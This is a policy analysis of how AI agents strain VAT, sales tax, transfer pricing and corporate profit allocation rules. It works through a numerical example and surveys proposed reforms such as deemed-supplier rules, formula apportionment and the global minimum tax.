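
### Foreign sellers who never register

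The household could also buy directly from an agent abroad. If the foreign seller ignores A's VAT, it can offer the service for 1,000 while S has to charge 1,200. A then collects nothing from the purchase, losing both the 200 of VAT and the 47.5 in wage and corporate taxes that it collected when the household bought from S.

The rules already cover this sale. International guidelines assign VAT on a digital service to the customer's country, and governments still treat them as the agreed framework for digital trade, according to OECD (2026). A business customer declares the VAT under the reverse charge. A foreign seller to households must register with the customer's country, usually through a simplified online system, and charge that country's VAT. Every OECD country with a VAT now has rules for foreign online sellers, according to VATupdate.

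Many sellers comply with VAT rules. In the EU, a company can register in one member country and use the One Stop Shop to pay the VAT it owes in all of them. Businesses declared more than €38 billion through this system and its counterpart for imported goods in 2025, up 17 percent in a year (*EU VAT reforms net €38 billion in 2025, reshape e-commerce taxation*, The Brussels Times, 2026). More than 193,000 businesses had registered by the end of the year. These figures don't show how many sellers did not register, and a tax office has little power over a small company with no staff or assets in its country.

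Legislators have therefore made some platforms responsible for the tax. The law treats such a platform as a "deemed supplier", as if it had bought the product from the seller and resold it to the customer. If the household found its foreign bookkeeper through one of these platforms, the platform would owe A the 200. The tax office could then deal with a few large companies that already know who sold what to whom.

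EU law has several versions of this rule, and an intermediary's liability depends on which one applies. For electronic services sold through an app store or similar marketplace, the law presumes that the marketplace is the seller. *Intermediary or supplier?* (Matesanz, 2026) examines recent EU court rulings on when a platform counts as the supplier, including cases about Fenix International, which runs the subscription site OnlyFans, and the games company Xyrality. Under ViDA, platforms for short-term accommodation and road passenger transport must meet new deemed-supplier rules from July 2028. *EU leaders agree on tighter VAT rules* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that finance ministers agreed in November 2026 that platforms based outside the EU will also be responsible for VAT on all goods they sell into it from July 2028, whatever the value.

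It isn't clear that any of these rules covers a company that provides a shopping agent. In *AI agents as Intermediaries*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Briselius (2025) tested the rules for goods against the shopping agents on the market. He concluded that the general rule on intermediaries doesn't apply, because the provider neither sells in its own name nor has enough power over the sale. The provider does facilitate the sale under the separate rule for online marketplaces, but lawyers could disagree about whether it fits the exceptions. Briselius points out that the provider knows at least as much about the purchase as a platform would.

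That knowledge is a good reason to extend the deemed-supplier rule to agent providers, for services as well as goods. Before the agent pays, the provider could check whether the seller is registered for VAT and, if not, collect the tax itself. The rule would miss people who run a freely available agent on their own computer, because no provider sees those purchases. It would still cover most sales if most households use agents from a few large companies.

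A second gap comes from the definition of an electronic service. Beretta (2026), in *The Treatment of AI-Powered Services under European VAT*, examines the EU's requirement that such a service involve only "minimal human intervention". The EU generally taxes electronic services to households where the customer lives, but it taxes many other services where the seller is based. If an EU household buys bookkeeping from a company outside the EU, the household's country can charge VAT when an agent does the work, but the sale may fall outside EU VAT when an accountant does much of it. The 200 could thus depend on how much of the work a person did, which a tax office abroad can hardly check. The distinction would disappear if all services that people buy remotely were taxed where the customer lives.

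Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (2026) cites a McKinsey forecast that AI agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of global sales a year by 2030. At an OECD forum in January 2026, officials from more than 100 countries and business representatives named AI and cryptocurrency as "emerging challenges" for VAT, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Identifies Crypto and AI As Challenges to VAT Systems* (2026). OECD guidance already covers simplified registration for foreign sellers and the liability of platforms, the two areas where a rule for agents would fit.

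If household payments to foreign AI sellers grow faster than the VAT those sellers declare, some VAT may be going uncollected. Payment reports could track these payments if the money goes through banks or card companies. Falling sales among domestic firms offering the same service would be weaker evidence, because customers may have stopped buying the service altogether.

### Households that do the work themselves

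A household with a capable agent may not need a bookkeeper. Suppose the household runs a freely available model and buys only the computing, for 250 before VAT, from the data centre in country C. It pays 300 including VAT instead of 1,200, and the VAT falls from 200 to 50.

A's loss depends on what the household does with the 900 it saves. If it spends all of it on goods and services taxed at 20 percent, 150 of the 900 is VAT, which brings A's VAT revenue back to 200. If people in A also produce those goods and services, with the same mix of wages and profit as in the human version, the remaining 750 brings in another 247.5 in wage and corporate taxes.

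| What the household does with the 900 | VAT | Wage and corporate taxes | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had it, because it bought from S | 200 | 47.5 | 247.5 |
| Spends it on taxed products made in A | 200 | 247.5 | 447.5 |
| Spends it on taxed imports | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Saves it, or spends it on holidays abroad | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A could gain from do-it-yourself work, because most of the money the household used to pay S went to M's owners in B. The household's savings also bring in VAT if it later spends them in A.

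VAT itself would cause part of the switch. Without VAT, the household would do the work itself if it valued the time and trouble at less than 750, the difference between 1,000 and 250. With VAT, the limit rises to 900. Households that value their time and trouble at between 750 and 900 do the work only because of the tax, which wastes effort. Korinek and Lockwood regard this kind of distortion as one of the main limits on high consumption taxes. It used to be limited because few people wanted to spend their weekends on bookkeeping, but an agent removes most of that work.

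One possible response, which follows from Korinek and Lockwood's analysis, is to charge a higher VAT rate on whatever people need to do the work themselves. Recovering the whole 200 from 250 of computing would take a rate of 80 percent. That rate would also fall on people who use computing for other things, and would push households towards their own hardware or free services.

Free services are hard to tax because the customer pays no price. Italy has argued that users' data counts as payment, which could make the exchange subject to VAT. A European Commission working paper from November 2025 weakens the general argument but leaves room for VAT in narrower cases, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Data as Consideration?*. If advertising funds a free AI agent, some tax is still collected, because companies recover their advertising costs through the prices of products that carry VAT.

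A better fix is to widen the VAT base by cutting back exemptions and reduced rates, so that the household pays tax on the 900 whatever it buys. This wouldn't require monitoring what people do at home. Household budget surveys would show the switch as lower spending on bookkeeping, design or translation and higher spending on computing. If VAT receipts then fell relative to total household spending, that would suggest people are spending the savings on lightly taxed things.

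### Banks, hospitals and other exempt buyers

Most VAT systems exempt many financial and health services. An exempt bank or hospital charges its customers no VAT, but it can't deduct the VAT on its own purchases. If it buys agent services for 100 and the VAT rate is 20%, it pays 20 in VAT that it can't recover.

The bank can avoid most of that tax by building the agent itself. Suppose it buys 30 of computing, pays 6 of VAT on it, and pays its own staff 70 to do the rest. The total cost is 106 instead of 120, and A collects 14 less in VAT. The bank would still save money if the staff cost anything less than 84. At just under 84, it would use almost 114 of resources to produce something a specialist sells for 100 before VAT, which is the waste Diamond and Mirrlees warned about.

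The exemption also slows the replacement of staff. An ordinary company saves money by replacing 100 of labour cost with any agent service priced below 100, but an exempt company saves money only if the price is below about 83, because VAT raises 83 to 100. Building an agent in-house weakens this effect. If 30 of computing could do all the work, the bank would pay 36 including VAT, and A would collect 6 in VAT instead of 35 in wage taxes.

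For these buyers, moving steps inside a corporate group can reduce VAT, so the tax fails that test. If a sister company sells the bank an agent service, VAT is charged on the transfer price. At a 20% rate, cutting that price from 100 to 50 cuts the tax from 20 to 10. Many countries also let companies under common ownership register as a single VAT payer, and sales between them then carry no VAT.

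The most complete fix is to end the exemption, so that the bank charges VAT on its services and deducts VAT on its purchases. It would then have no tax reason to build services in-house instead of buying them. This is difficult for loans and deposits, because banks often earn money from the gap between lending and deposit rates and charge no separate fee. Governments are also reluctant to tax hospital treatment. They could instead refund hospitals the VAT on outside services, which would remove the bias, but A would lose the 20.

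As a partial solution, EU law lets exempt bodies set up a joint organisation and, under certain conditions, receive its services free of VAT. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Tax Alert 214* covers an EU court judgment on this exemption. Hospitals that ran an agent together in this way would share the cost of building it, but A would still collect only the VAT on the computing.

The European Commission has been reconsidering how finance is taxed. Its minutes list a provisional meeting on 28 May 2026 to present studies on financial services and on VAT after ViDA (European Commission, 2026). According to Deloitte's *EU Tax Framework for the Financial Sector*, the Commission's final report on taxing the sector found structural problems and considered options from simplification to fundamental reform.

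A tax office could spot this leak in the accounts of exempt organisations. Their spending on computing would rise while their spending on outside services fell, and the VAT they couldn't deduct would fall as a share of their total costs.

### Private purchases through a company

Someone who owns a small company can have it buy things for the household. Suppose the owner of a one-person consultancy orders architectural drawings for a family home and has the company pay the bill of 1,200, which includes 200 of VAT. The company deducts the VAT as if the drawings were for its business, so A collects no VAT on the purchase. The company also subtracts the remaining 1,000 from its profit, which costs A another 250 in corporate tax.

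Business owners charged personal purchases to their companies long before AI, but agents make this harder to detect. An agent may draft letters to clients and plan the owner's holiday, while its provider sends the company one bill for both. An inspector can question a consultancy's purchase of a sofa much more easily than part of a monthly computing bill.

EU law already treats some private use of business purchases as a taxable sale to the owner, but the tax office has to know how much of the use was private. Agent providers could offer separate business and personal accounts, and tax offices could refuse deductions for accounts that mix the two. A simpler rule would let businesses deduct a fixed share of the tax, as some countries do for company cars. A 50 percent limit would recover 100 of the 200 if all the use was private, but it would overcharge an owner who used the agent only for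 work.

Tax offices could look for small companies that spend a lot on agents compared with their sales, particularly those that claim VAT refunds year after year. A fall in personal AI subscriptions, matched by a rise among one-person companies, would suggest that more people were buying AI for personal use through a company.

### How US sales taxes differ

American state sales taxes don't let businesses deduct the tax they paid on their inputs, as a value added tax does. A business can usually buy something free of sales tax if it will resell it unchanged, but software it uses in its own work often doesn't qualify. Many states also don't tax professional services such as bookkeeping. A state may therefore tax a company's purchase of an AI tool but not a household's purchase of the service the company produces with it.

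A state's revenue may depend on what the seller calls its product. MYCPE ONE's *Will Governments Eventually Tax AI Agents* (2026), an article from a training company for accountants, describes two AI companies that sold nearly identical automation services. One sold its service as software and paid tax in more than 20 states, while the other sold it as a managed professional service and paid in four. The article doesn't name the companies, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

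The table applies an 8 percent sales tax to the example, with the pre-tax prices unchanged.

| What the state taxes | From M's sale to S (850) | From S's sale to the household (1,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, but not professional services | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| The same, but M calls its product a professional service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both software and household services | 68 | 80 | 148 |
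| Household purchases only | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Taxing business software also makes revenue depend on the number of companies in the chain. If M used software from another company that charged it 600, a state that taxes software would collect a further 48. If the two companies merged, the state would no longer collect the 48. A turnover tax has the same flaw on a larger scale. The flaw gives large AI companies that make everything themselves an advantage over specialists.

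States could repair the tax by covering the services that households buy and exempting what businesses buy, which would give the result in the last row of the table. But exempting business software would cost them money immediately, and extending the tax to services would anger accountants, lawyers and their clients. States that extended the tax to services without exempting business software would get the result in the third row, where the same bookkeeping is taxed twice. If a company describes the same product as software in one state and as a service in another, that is one sign that revenue depends on how products are labeled.

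## Pricing what one company's agents do for its affiliates

VAT on the household's purchase stays at 200 whatever seller S pays AI company M, but A's corporate tax depends on that payment. If S and M have different owners, they bargain over the fee, settling on 850 in the example. If one parent company owns both, it can set the fee that produces the smallest tax bill.

Raising the fee from 850 to 890 cuts S's profit from 50 to 10 and its corporate tax in A from 12.5 to 2.5. If B taxes profit at 15 percent, M pays an extra 6 there and the group saves 4 overall, unless A has a withholding tax on the fee. The parent could shift much less profit this way when people did the work, because 800 of the 1,000 went to employees in A. Once an affiliate's software replaces those employees, most of the revenue from the sale goes to the affiliate at a price set within the group.

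Under the arm's-length principle, however, S must calculate its taxable profit as if it had paid what unrelated firms would have agreed.

### How a tax office checks the fee

The OECD's *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (2022), which many countries follow, describe the standard procedure. The tax office first works out what the two companies do for each other. It starts with the written contract but goes by the companies' behaviour if the two differ. In one of the OECD's examples, a parent licenses technology to a subsidiary for a royalty. The parent also finds the customers, supplies staff and helps deliver the work. The OECD concludes that the parent is running the business, so the licence is the wrong transaction to price.

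The tax office then lists what each company does, which assets it uses and which risks it takes. S finds customers and deals with complaints, while M owns and runs the model. The tax office needs to establish which of them would lose money if a competitor released a better model, because unrelated firms expect a higher profit for taking a bigger risk.

After that, the tax office chooses a pricing method and looks for comparables, which are similar dealings between unrelated parties. A sale by M to an outside customer would be an internal comparable, and a deal between two other companies would be an external one. The tax office adjusts for differences that affect the price, such as contract terms or market conditions. If it can't do that with reasonable accuracy, it should look for a better comparable or another method. In practice, the method depends heavily on which comparables exist.

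### The main methods

The comparable price method uses what unrelated parties pay for the same thing. The OECD prefers it when it is as reliable as the alternatives. The cost plus method adds the mark-up that independent suppliers earn to the supplier's costs. The resale price method subtracts the gross margin that an independent reseller would keep from the customer's price.

The net margin method compares S's operating profit, as a percentage of sales, costs or assets, with that of independent firms doing similar work. A profit split combines what S and M earn from the sale and divides the total according to what each contributed. In the example, the total is 650, or the household's 1,000 less S's 100 of labour and the 250 that M pays the data centre.

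The table applies each method to the household's purchase. The net margin benchmark comes from the human-run seller in the original example, which spent 800 on labour and earned 200. The other benchmarks are illustrative.

| Method | Benchmark | Fee | S's profit | Corporate tax in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable price | The same service sells openly for 400 | 400 | 500 | 125 |
| Cost plus | M's costs of 250 plus 20 percent | 300 | 600 | 150 |
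| Resale price | Independent resellers keep 15 percent of sales | 850 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Net margin on sales | The human-run seller earns 20 percent | 700 | 200 | 50 |
| Net margin on labour cost | The human-run seller earns 25 percent | 875 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Profit split | S contributes a fifth of the value | 770 | 130 | 32.5 |

Cost plus produces the highest tax in A because M's costs of 250 leave out whatever it spent building the model. The method works better for routine suppliers than for a company with a valuable model.

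The two net margin rows use the same independent firm, yet one gives A eight times as much tax as the other. Whether the tax office measures profit against sales or labour cost hardly matters for the human-run seller, but it matters for S because agents have cut its labour cost by seven-eighths while its sales have stayed the same. A group that wants to pay little tax in A would measure S's profit against labour cost, and a 10 percent mark-up on that cost gives exactly the fee of 890. But measuring against sales could give A too much tax if S does little more than pass on M's work.

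### What agents change

S's agents might call on M's model thousands of times for one client, without a contract or invoice for any single call. The OECD's guidelines cover dealings that a group never recorded, and the tax office can infer the terms from what the companies did. Logs could make this easier than it was with human staff, because they can record which company's agent requested what. A's auditors would need the group to keep the logs, and might need B's help to get them.

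The group can also add steps. Suppose it sets up a coordinating company in a low-tax country, which forwards S's requests to M's model and keeps 40. S now pays 890 and the household gets the same service. When a group splits up closely connected work like this, the OECD tells auditors to find out how the pieces depend on each other and who coordinates them. If a simple program does the forwarding, an independent buyer would presumably pay much less than 40 for it.

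Tax authorities often establish who does what by questioning people. They increasingly want commercial documents and interviews with managers, according to Financier Worldwide's *Navigating transfer pricing disputes*. An interview is less informative if the manager only approved what an agent proposed. In *The Impact of AI Tools on Transfer Pricing and Value Creation*, Starkov, Braukmann and other economists at the consultancy NERA ask how to apply the arm's-length principle when significant people functions become "less human".

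Comparables also become harder to find. The OECD does not accept dealings inside other corporate groups as evidence, so if agents buy mostly from affiliates, there will be fewer prices to compare. Auditors often use databases of company accounts instead, but these usually show results for whole companies, and firms that still employ bookkeepers are a poor match for S.

The choice of method also affects what A's tax office can see. If the office tests only S's profit margin, the OECD thinks it generally has no reason to ask for M's financial data, beyond the group reports that large multinationals already file. The office might accept a profit of 25 for S without learning that M earns 625 on the same sale. A profit split requires financial data from both companies. It suits groups whose companies work closely together and each contribute something valuable, but somebody still has to decide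 what S's contribution is worth.

### Where profit belongs when software makes the decisions

Under the OECD's rules, profit from a risky investment generally goes to the company that controls the risk and can afford the losses. A company controls a risk if it is able to decide whether to take it and how to respond to it, and actually makes those decisions. A company that only holds meetings to approve decisions made elsewhere doesn't control the risk.

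A similar test applies to intangibles such as patents, brands and trained models. The tax office looks at which companies develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit (DEMPE) the intangible. A company that owns a model may still have to pay most of the profit from it to affiliates that do this work.

*The Functional Fallacy* (Collier and Dykes, 2025) criticises the emphasis on conduct, arguing that it is often hard to work out legal rights from what employees do and that tax authorities sometimes skip this step. In a typical dispute, a research subsidiary is paid its costs plus a small mark-up. The local tax office says the subsidiary's staff made important decisions, so it deserves some of the profit from the resulting invention, even though its contract gives it none. Dykes is a partner at the accountancy firm PwC, whose multinational clients would often benefit from more weight on contracts.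 But the criticism applies even more strongly to agents, because it is harder still to infer what two companies agreed from what their software did.

Collier and van Elzelingen (2026), in *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules*, point out that the rules don't expressly require a human to make the important decisions. But the rules do assume that an identifiable decision-maker works in an identifiable country. Tax scholars and advisers have suggested several places where the profit could belong if M's agents retrain the model, choose which customers to pursue and set the prices.

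Treating the model as a capital asset would give the profit to its owner, M, much as a haulage company keeps the profit from its lorries. In *Transfer Pricing in the AI Era*, written for the accountancy firm BDO South Africa, Stelloh and Madiba call this approach administratively straightforward but warn that it may undervalue affiliates that train or refine the model. It would also let a group move profit by transferring legal ownership to a company in a low-tax country, which the OECD's tests are meant to prevent. According to Kroll's *OECD Releases 2022 Update to Its Transfer Pricing Guidelines*, a company that funds an investment without controlling its risks is entitled only to a risk-free return. If M had put 1,000 into the model behind this sale without controlling the risks, and the risk-free rate were 3 percent, it would keep 30 of its 600 profit. The other 570 would go to the affiliates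 that control the risks.

Profit could be attributed to the countries where the model's developers live, because their choices largely determine how well it works. This fits the current rules best while people still do most of the development. It gets harder when a team is spread over several countries, a problem Silberztein and Guillaume (2022) discuss for remote workers in *Does Intangible Ownership Move with the People That Perform the DEMPE Functions?* It gets harder still when a model improves itself, and Stelloh and Madiba ask who is performing the "enhancement" in that case, and where. If the answer is always the original developers, their country could keep a claim to the profit for years after they left.

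*Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) argues that the profit should be taxable where the AI's users are. Programmers can work anywhere and servers can be in a tax haven, but the group can't move its customers. In the example, A would gain the right to tax M's 600 and would collect 150 at its 25 percent rate. The proposal is a new tax on AI as a separate legal person, at a rate that rises with the harm the AI causes. It would therefore replace the arm's-length rules for this income rather than interpret them. It also needs a definition of a user. S's agent uses M's model, but the household uses the result, and the two could be in different countries.

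One option is to tax the profit in C, where the data centre is. Corporate tax traditionally applies where production takes place, and the data centre is the most visible part of the production. In *Taxation and AI*, Kasy (2025) asks where production happens for AI and warns that groups can use fictitious prices for data and algorithms to move profits. But computing already has a market price, which weakens the case for taxing the profit in C. D, which is independent, charges 250 and earns 50. If M owned the data centre, an arm's-length price would still give the data centre roughly that much for the computing, and no obvious claim to the profit from the model.

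Another approach would be to look for the people who decide what the agents may do. In an OECD example, an investor hires a fund manager, who chooses the investments each day. The investor still controls the risk by deciding how much money to commit, how much risk to accept and when to dismiss the manager. By the same reasoning, a company could count as controlling the risks of an agent's work if its managers set the budget and goals, understand the results and can shut the agent down. Stelloh and Madiba similarly describe the option of treating AI as an extension of the workforce and giving weight to the company that funds, supervises or controls it.

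Attributing profit to the people who supervise the agents is probably the most natural way to apply the current rules, because it keeps people responsible without assuming that they make every decision. But it could make profit very easy to move. If ten managers supervise agents that replaced a department of several hundred people, a group could relocate those ten and claim that the profit moved with them. An auditor could object if the managers didn't understand the agents' decisions well enough to control them, but people who do may become harder to find as the agents improve.

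These dealings are hard to price because M can serve customers in fifty countries with the same model at the same time. *The Mirage of Mobile Capital* (Cui, 2023) argues that it makes little sense to call an asset like this mobile. The right to tax its income is what moves, and tax law assigns that right somewhat arbitrarily. If Cui is right, better evidence about agents will not show where the profit truly arises, and governments will have to choose where to tax it. They could use a formula or a minimum tax instead of arm's-length prices, but for now groups that use agents have to price their dealings under the existing rules.

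### Using public prices for model access

AI companies offer an unusual amount of evidence about price because many publish price lists for access to their models, often with a charge per unit of text or other output. If M sells the same service to outsiders for 400, A's tax office has a strong case that S should pay 400 too. S would then earn 500 and A would collect 125 in tax, ten times what it would collect with a fee of 850.

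The OECD also considers what options each company realistically had, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on a perfect match. An independent S wouldn't pay 850 for something it could buy elsewhere for 400 unless M's version was worth at least 450 more. The group would have to explain where that extra value came from.

It might cite the number of purchases. The OECD gives the example of a company that sells 1,000 tons of a product to an affiliate at $80 a ton and 500 tons to an outsider at $100. The lower price may be an ordinary bulk discount. S probably buys more than a typical outside customer, so a volume adjustment would usually lower its fee below 400, not raise it towards 850. With a 25 percent discount, the fee would be 300 and A would collect 150.

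A group could also try to manufacture a comparable by selling a few units to an outsider at a very high price. The OECD warns that a small volume of outside sales is unlikely to be a reliable guide to pricing much larger sales within the group.

Custom models are a better reason for a higher fee. M may have adapted its model for bookkeeping in country A and added checks that outside customers don't get. The tax office could start from 400 and add a return on the cost of the extra work, or estimate how much more S can earn with the custom version. But if S's staff supplied the corrections that improved the model, S contributed part of the value and shouldn't pay M for all of it.

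The 850 may also pay for things other than access to the model, such as a brand, customer records or protection against legal claims. A's auditors could ask the group to price each one separately. If access accounts for 400, the group has to justify the remaining 450 with the other items. S's client records may also help M improve its model, and an independent S might ask for payment or a discount in return.

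The tax office should use a price from when S bought the service, because companies can change their list prices several times a year. Cui notes that owners of intangibles charge different prices in different countries, depending on what customers will pay. A price from a rich country may therefore be a poor guide to what an independent firm in a poorer one would agree to pay. M's public price could also be temporarily low because M is trying to win customers, which the OECD counts as a relevant business strategy.

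Public prices should be among the best comparables for everyday services that many companies sell, but they would be much weaker evidence for a specialised model that produces most of a group's profit. They are least useful when a group uses its best models only internally. The tax office could then look at competitors' prices, but it would have to adjust for differences in quality, perhaps by testing the group's model and a competitor's on the same work.

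### What courts have made of such valuations

Courts have spent years on similar questions about technology that people developed. In *Facebook v. Commissioner* (2025), the US Tax Court valued rights to Facebook's online platform that the company had transferred to its Irish subsidiary in 2010. Facebook valued them at about $6.3 billion, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) argued for almost $20 billion. The court accepted the IRS's general method, which estimates the value from future profits, but rejected several of the IRS's assumptions and arrived at about $7.8 billion.

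Valuations like this depend heavily on the discount rate, the annual return that investors require. An asset that earns 100 a year forever is worth 1,000 if investors require 10 percent and 500 if they require 20 percent. For an AI model that may be obsolete in two years, the expected lifetime matters at least as much. If M's model earns 600 a year, it brings in 1,200 over two years and 3,000 over five, before discounting.

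The American medical device maker Medtronic has been in court over what its Puerto Rican affiliate should pay for its technology. Medtronic relied on a licence it had granted to a competitor, Pacesetter, and the dispute is partly about whether that deal was comparable. A US appeals court sent the case back to the Tax Court in 2018 and again in 2025, about two decades after the tax years in question. Since a real agreement between unrelated companies didn't settle this dispute quickly, a public price list wouldn't necessarily do so in other cases.

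In Swedish and Italian cases described in Chambers' *Transfer Pricing 2026* (2026), courts also looked to economic reality rather than legal ownership to decide who received the income from intangibles. Chambers notes that routine marketing, distribution and administration don't give a company a claim to an intangible unless it also has a strategic role and takes risks. That would hurt A if S is only a sales office for M's model, but it would also hurt M if M is little more than a legal owner.

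### How much profit groups already move

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (2022), by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, gives the best-known estimate, that multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries, or more than $600 billion, to tax havens in 2015. Wier and Zucman later put the shifted profits for 2019 at almost $1 trillion and the lost tax at about 10 percent of worldwide corporate tax revenue.

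The economists compare profits with wages. Foreign-owned companies in tax havens report far more profit per dollar of wages than local companies do, and the economists treat most of the excess as shifted profit. They then use data on payments between countries, such as royalties and interest, to estimate which countries it came from.

Other economists dispute the size of these losses. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson found that some widely used US statistics can count the same income more than once when one foreign affiliate owns another. Correcting for this greatly reduces some estimates of profit shifting by US companies. Kimberly Clausing replied that the losses are still large in tax data that avoid the problem. Fatih Guvenen and colleagues instead divided US groups' profits among countries according to where the groups pay staff and sell to outside customers. This reassigned to the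 United States 38 percent of the income from US direct investment abroad.

All of these methods need a benchmark for where profits should be, and agents will make wages a less reliable one. Suppose a company in B builds its own model with a small team and earns 600 on 20 of wages. The comparison with ordinary local firms would classify most of its profit as shifted, even if every important decision and all the work happened in B. As more local companies replace staff with agents, their ratios of profit to wages will rise too, which could make real profit shifting look smaller. Changes in these estimates over the next few years will therefore be hard to interpret.

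The mechanism behind the estimates applies directly to AI models. In *Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* (Dyrda, Hong and colleagues, 2026), multinationals are modelled as using the same intangibles around the world while an affiliate in a low-tax country owns them and receives the income. Agents increase the share of a company's spending that can go to such an affiliate as payment for intangibles. Labour in A took up 80 percent of the sale in the human version, whereas the fee to M takes up 85 percent in the agent version.

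### How a wrong price shows in the accounts

When the fee rises from 850 to 890, S's profit margin falls from 5 percent of sales to 1 percent. A low margin doesn't prove mispricing, because S may be a routine reseller or may have had a bad year. The OECD says a tax office shouldn't tax a company more simply for earning less than average. A sudden drop is more suspicious if S's sales and other costs haven't changed and the only difference is a new contract with an affiliate.

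An unnaturally steady margin can be another warning sign. If S earns exactly 1 percent every year although its sales rise and fall, the group may be setting the fee after each year ends to leave S with a target profit. This can be legitimate if S really is a low-risk reseller. But if S's contract makes it bear the risk of losing customers, its margin should vary from year to year.

The most direct check is for auditors to multiply S's logged use of the model by the public price and compare the result with what S paid. In the example, the result would be 400, and S paid 850. If public prices halve while S's fee stays the same for the same amount of work, the group should be able to explain why. A fee set as a fixed percentage of sales deserves the same check, because it can rise with sales even if S uses the model less.

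M's side of the accounts can also help. Large groups file reports showing their profit, staff and tangible assets in each country. A company with a large profit, few employees and hardly any spending on development may legally own the model without controlling it. But an honest AI company run by a small team could look much the same, so auditors would need to find out who sets the model's budget, decides on major changes and answers for its failures. Stelloh and Madiba recommend that groups record who selects their models, provides the training data and monitors performance. Those records would help both companies and tax offices when they dispute whether a price is fair.

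Inconsistent descriptions are easier to detect. A group might tell A that the 850 is a royalty for a valuable model and tell B that M provides a routine computing service. Harshberger (2026) reports in *Tech Heats Up Growing Reporting Risks* that tax authorities are introducing AI tools to find inconsistencies in what companies report. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Transfer Pricing Enforcement Should Rouse MNEs to Act* (2026) predicts that algorithms will scan and flag filings before a traditional audit begins. *AI in Transfer Pricing* (2026) says companies use the same kind of technology to find comparables and prepare documents.

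These tools could reduce a long-standing disadvantage for tax offices. *Artificial Intelligence Agents in the control of Transfer Pricing*, published by the Inter-American Center of Tax Administrations (CIAT), notes that companies know much more about their dealings than auditors do and that searching for comparables is laborious. But a tax office that finds a good match in another company's confidential files may not be able to rely on it. The OECD considers it unfair to use such evidence unless the tax office can disclose enough for the taxpayer to defend itself. And if every similar sale takes place inside a corporate group, a faster search won't find an independent price.

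## Choosing how to divide profits among countries

Even a fair transfer price may leave country A with little to tax. If AI company M really earns most of the profit on the household's purchase, the arm's-length principle leaves that profit in country B, and A can tax only seller S's 50. To collect more, A needs different rules about which country may tax what.

### When a foreign company becomes taxable

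A country needs a legal link, called nexus, with a foreign company before it can tax the company's profit. Under most tax treaties, this link is a permanent establishment, usually a fixed place of business such as an office or factory. A person who regularly concludes contracts in the country on the company's behalf can also create one. Under the United Nations' model treaty, a company also has a permanent establishment if its employees or other personnel provide services in the country for six months or more in a year, according to *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (2026), an analysis from ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries.

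M meets none of these conditions. It has no office or staff in A, and its model runs on computers that belong to data centre D in country C. It could serve millions of customers in A without owing A any corporate tax.

Under the OECD's commentary on its model treaty, a website or program can't be a fixed place of business because it has no physical location. A server can be one, even if nobody works there, provided the company owns or leases it, keeps it in one place and uses it for a core part of the business. Paying another company for hosting usually doesn't count, so M probably has no permanent establishment at D's data centre either.

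Owning servers in A would make M taxable there, but M can serve A from somewhere else. A wouldn't gain much from the servers anyway, because it could tax only what an independent company would earn by running them. If that were 50, as it is for D, A would collect 12.5 in tax.

An AI agent doesn't create a permanent establishment by concluding contracts, because the usual treaty wording requires a "person", meaning a human being, a company or another body of people. M's software could sign a thousand contracts a day with households in A without making M taxable there, although a human salesman doing the same job might. S is a company, so it could create a permanent establishment for M if its software regularly sold on M's behalf. In the example, the group avoids this by having S buy the service from M and resell it in its own name.

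Governments could rewrite the treaties to cover software, but they would have to decide where the software acts. They would also have to change how much profit the new right lets a country tax, because under arm's-length rules A could tax little of M's profit if M has no staff, assets or risks in A.

### What A would collect under each rule

The table applies several rules to the household's purchase. It treats S and M as one group and the purchase as the group's whole business. D is independent and stays outside the calculation. A also collects 200 in VAT and 35 in wage taxes in every row.

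| Rule | What A taxes | A's tax on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules | S's 50 | 12.5 |
| Global minimum tax, if B takes the top-up | S's 50 | 12.5 |
| Global minimum tax, if A takes the top-up | S's 50, plus the top-up on M's 600 | 72.5 |
| Pillar One | S's 50, plus a quarter of the group's profit above 10 percent of sales | 46.9 |
| UN model treaty's formula for digital services | S's 50, plus 30 percent of M's profit | 57.5 |
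| Progressive global corporate tax | S's 50, plus half of the group's profit above 10 percent of sales | 81.3 |
| Formula based on sales | The group's 650 | 162.5 |
| Destination-based cash-flow tax | S's sales of 1,000 less labour of 100 | 225 |

A would need 295 from this column to get back to the 530 it collected when people did the work. None of the rules raises that much at a 25 percent rate.

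### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax, or Pillar Two, sets a minimum rate of 15 percent on the profit that groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million earn in each country. If B taxes M's 600 at 5 percent, it collects 30, and the top-up needed to reach the 15 percent minimum is 60.

The rules first exclude some profit to reflect real activity in B. This exclusion will eventually be 5 percent of payroll plus 5 percent of tangible assets there. If M had payroll of 40 and equipment worth 60 in B, the exclusion would be 5 and the top-up would fall only to 59.5. A company that owns its data centres would get a larger exclusion than one that rents its computing.

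B has the first claim on the 60 and can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If B doesn't, the claim passes to the country of the group's parent company. Under a backstop rule, other countries where the group operates can divide the rest in proportion to the group's employees and tangible assets there. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* sets out the same order. A would get the whole 60 if the parent were in A and B didn't collect it. If A were instead one of several countries using the backstop, it would get less, and its share would shrink as agents replaced S's staff.

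Low-tax countries have a good reason to collect the minimum tax themselves. In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) discusses a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect substantial windfalls from the tax. Speck asks whether it is working as intended or whether countries will keep competing for multinationals in other ways, including through tax incentives.

B could try to return the 60 to M as a subsidy. The OECD's rules now let some tax incentives count as tax paid, but *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (OECD, 2026) caps the allowance at 5.5 percent of payroll or of depreciation on tangible assets, whichever is larger. With 40 of payroll and less than that in depreciation, M could use only 2.2. A data centre operator could use much more because its depreciation is larger.

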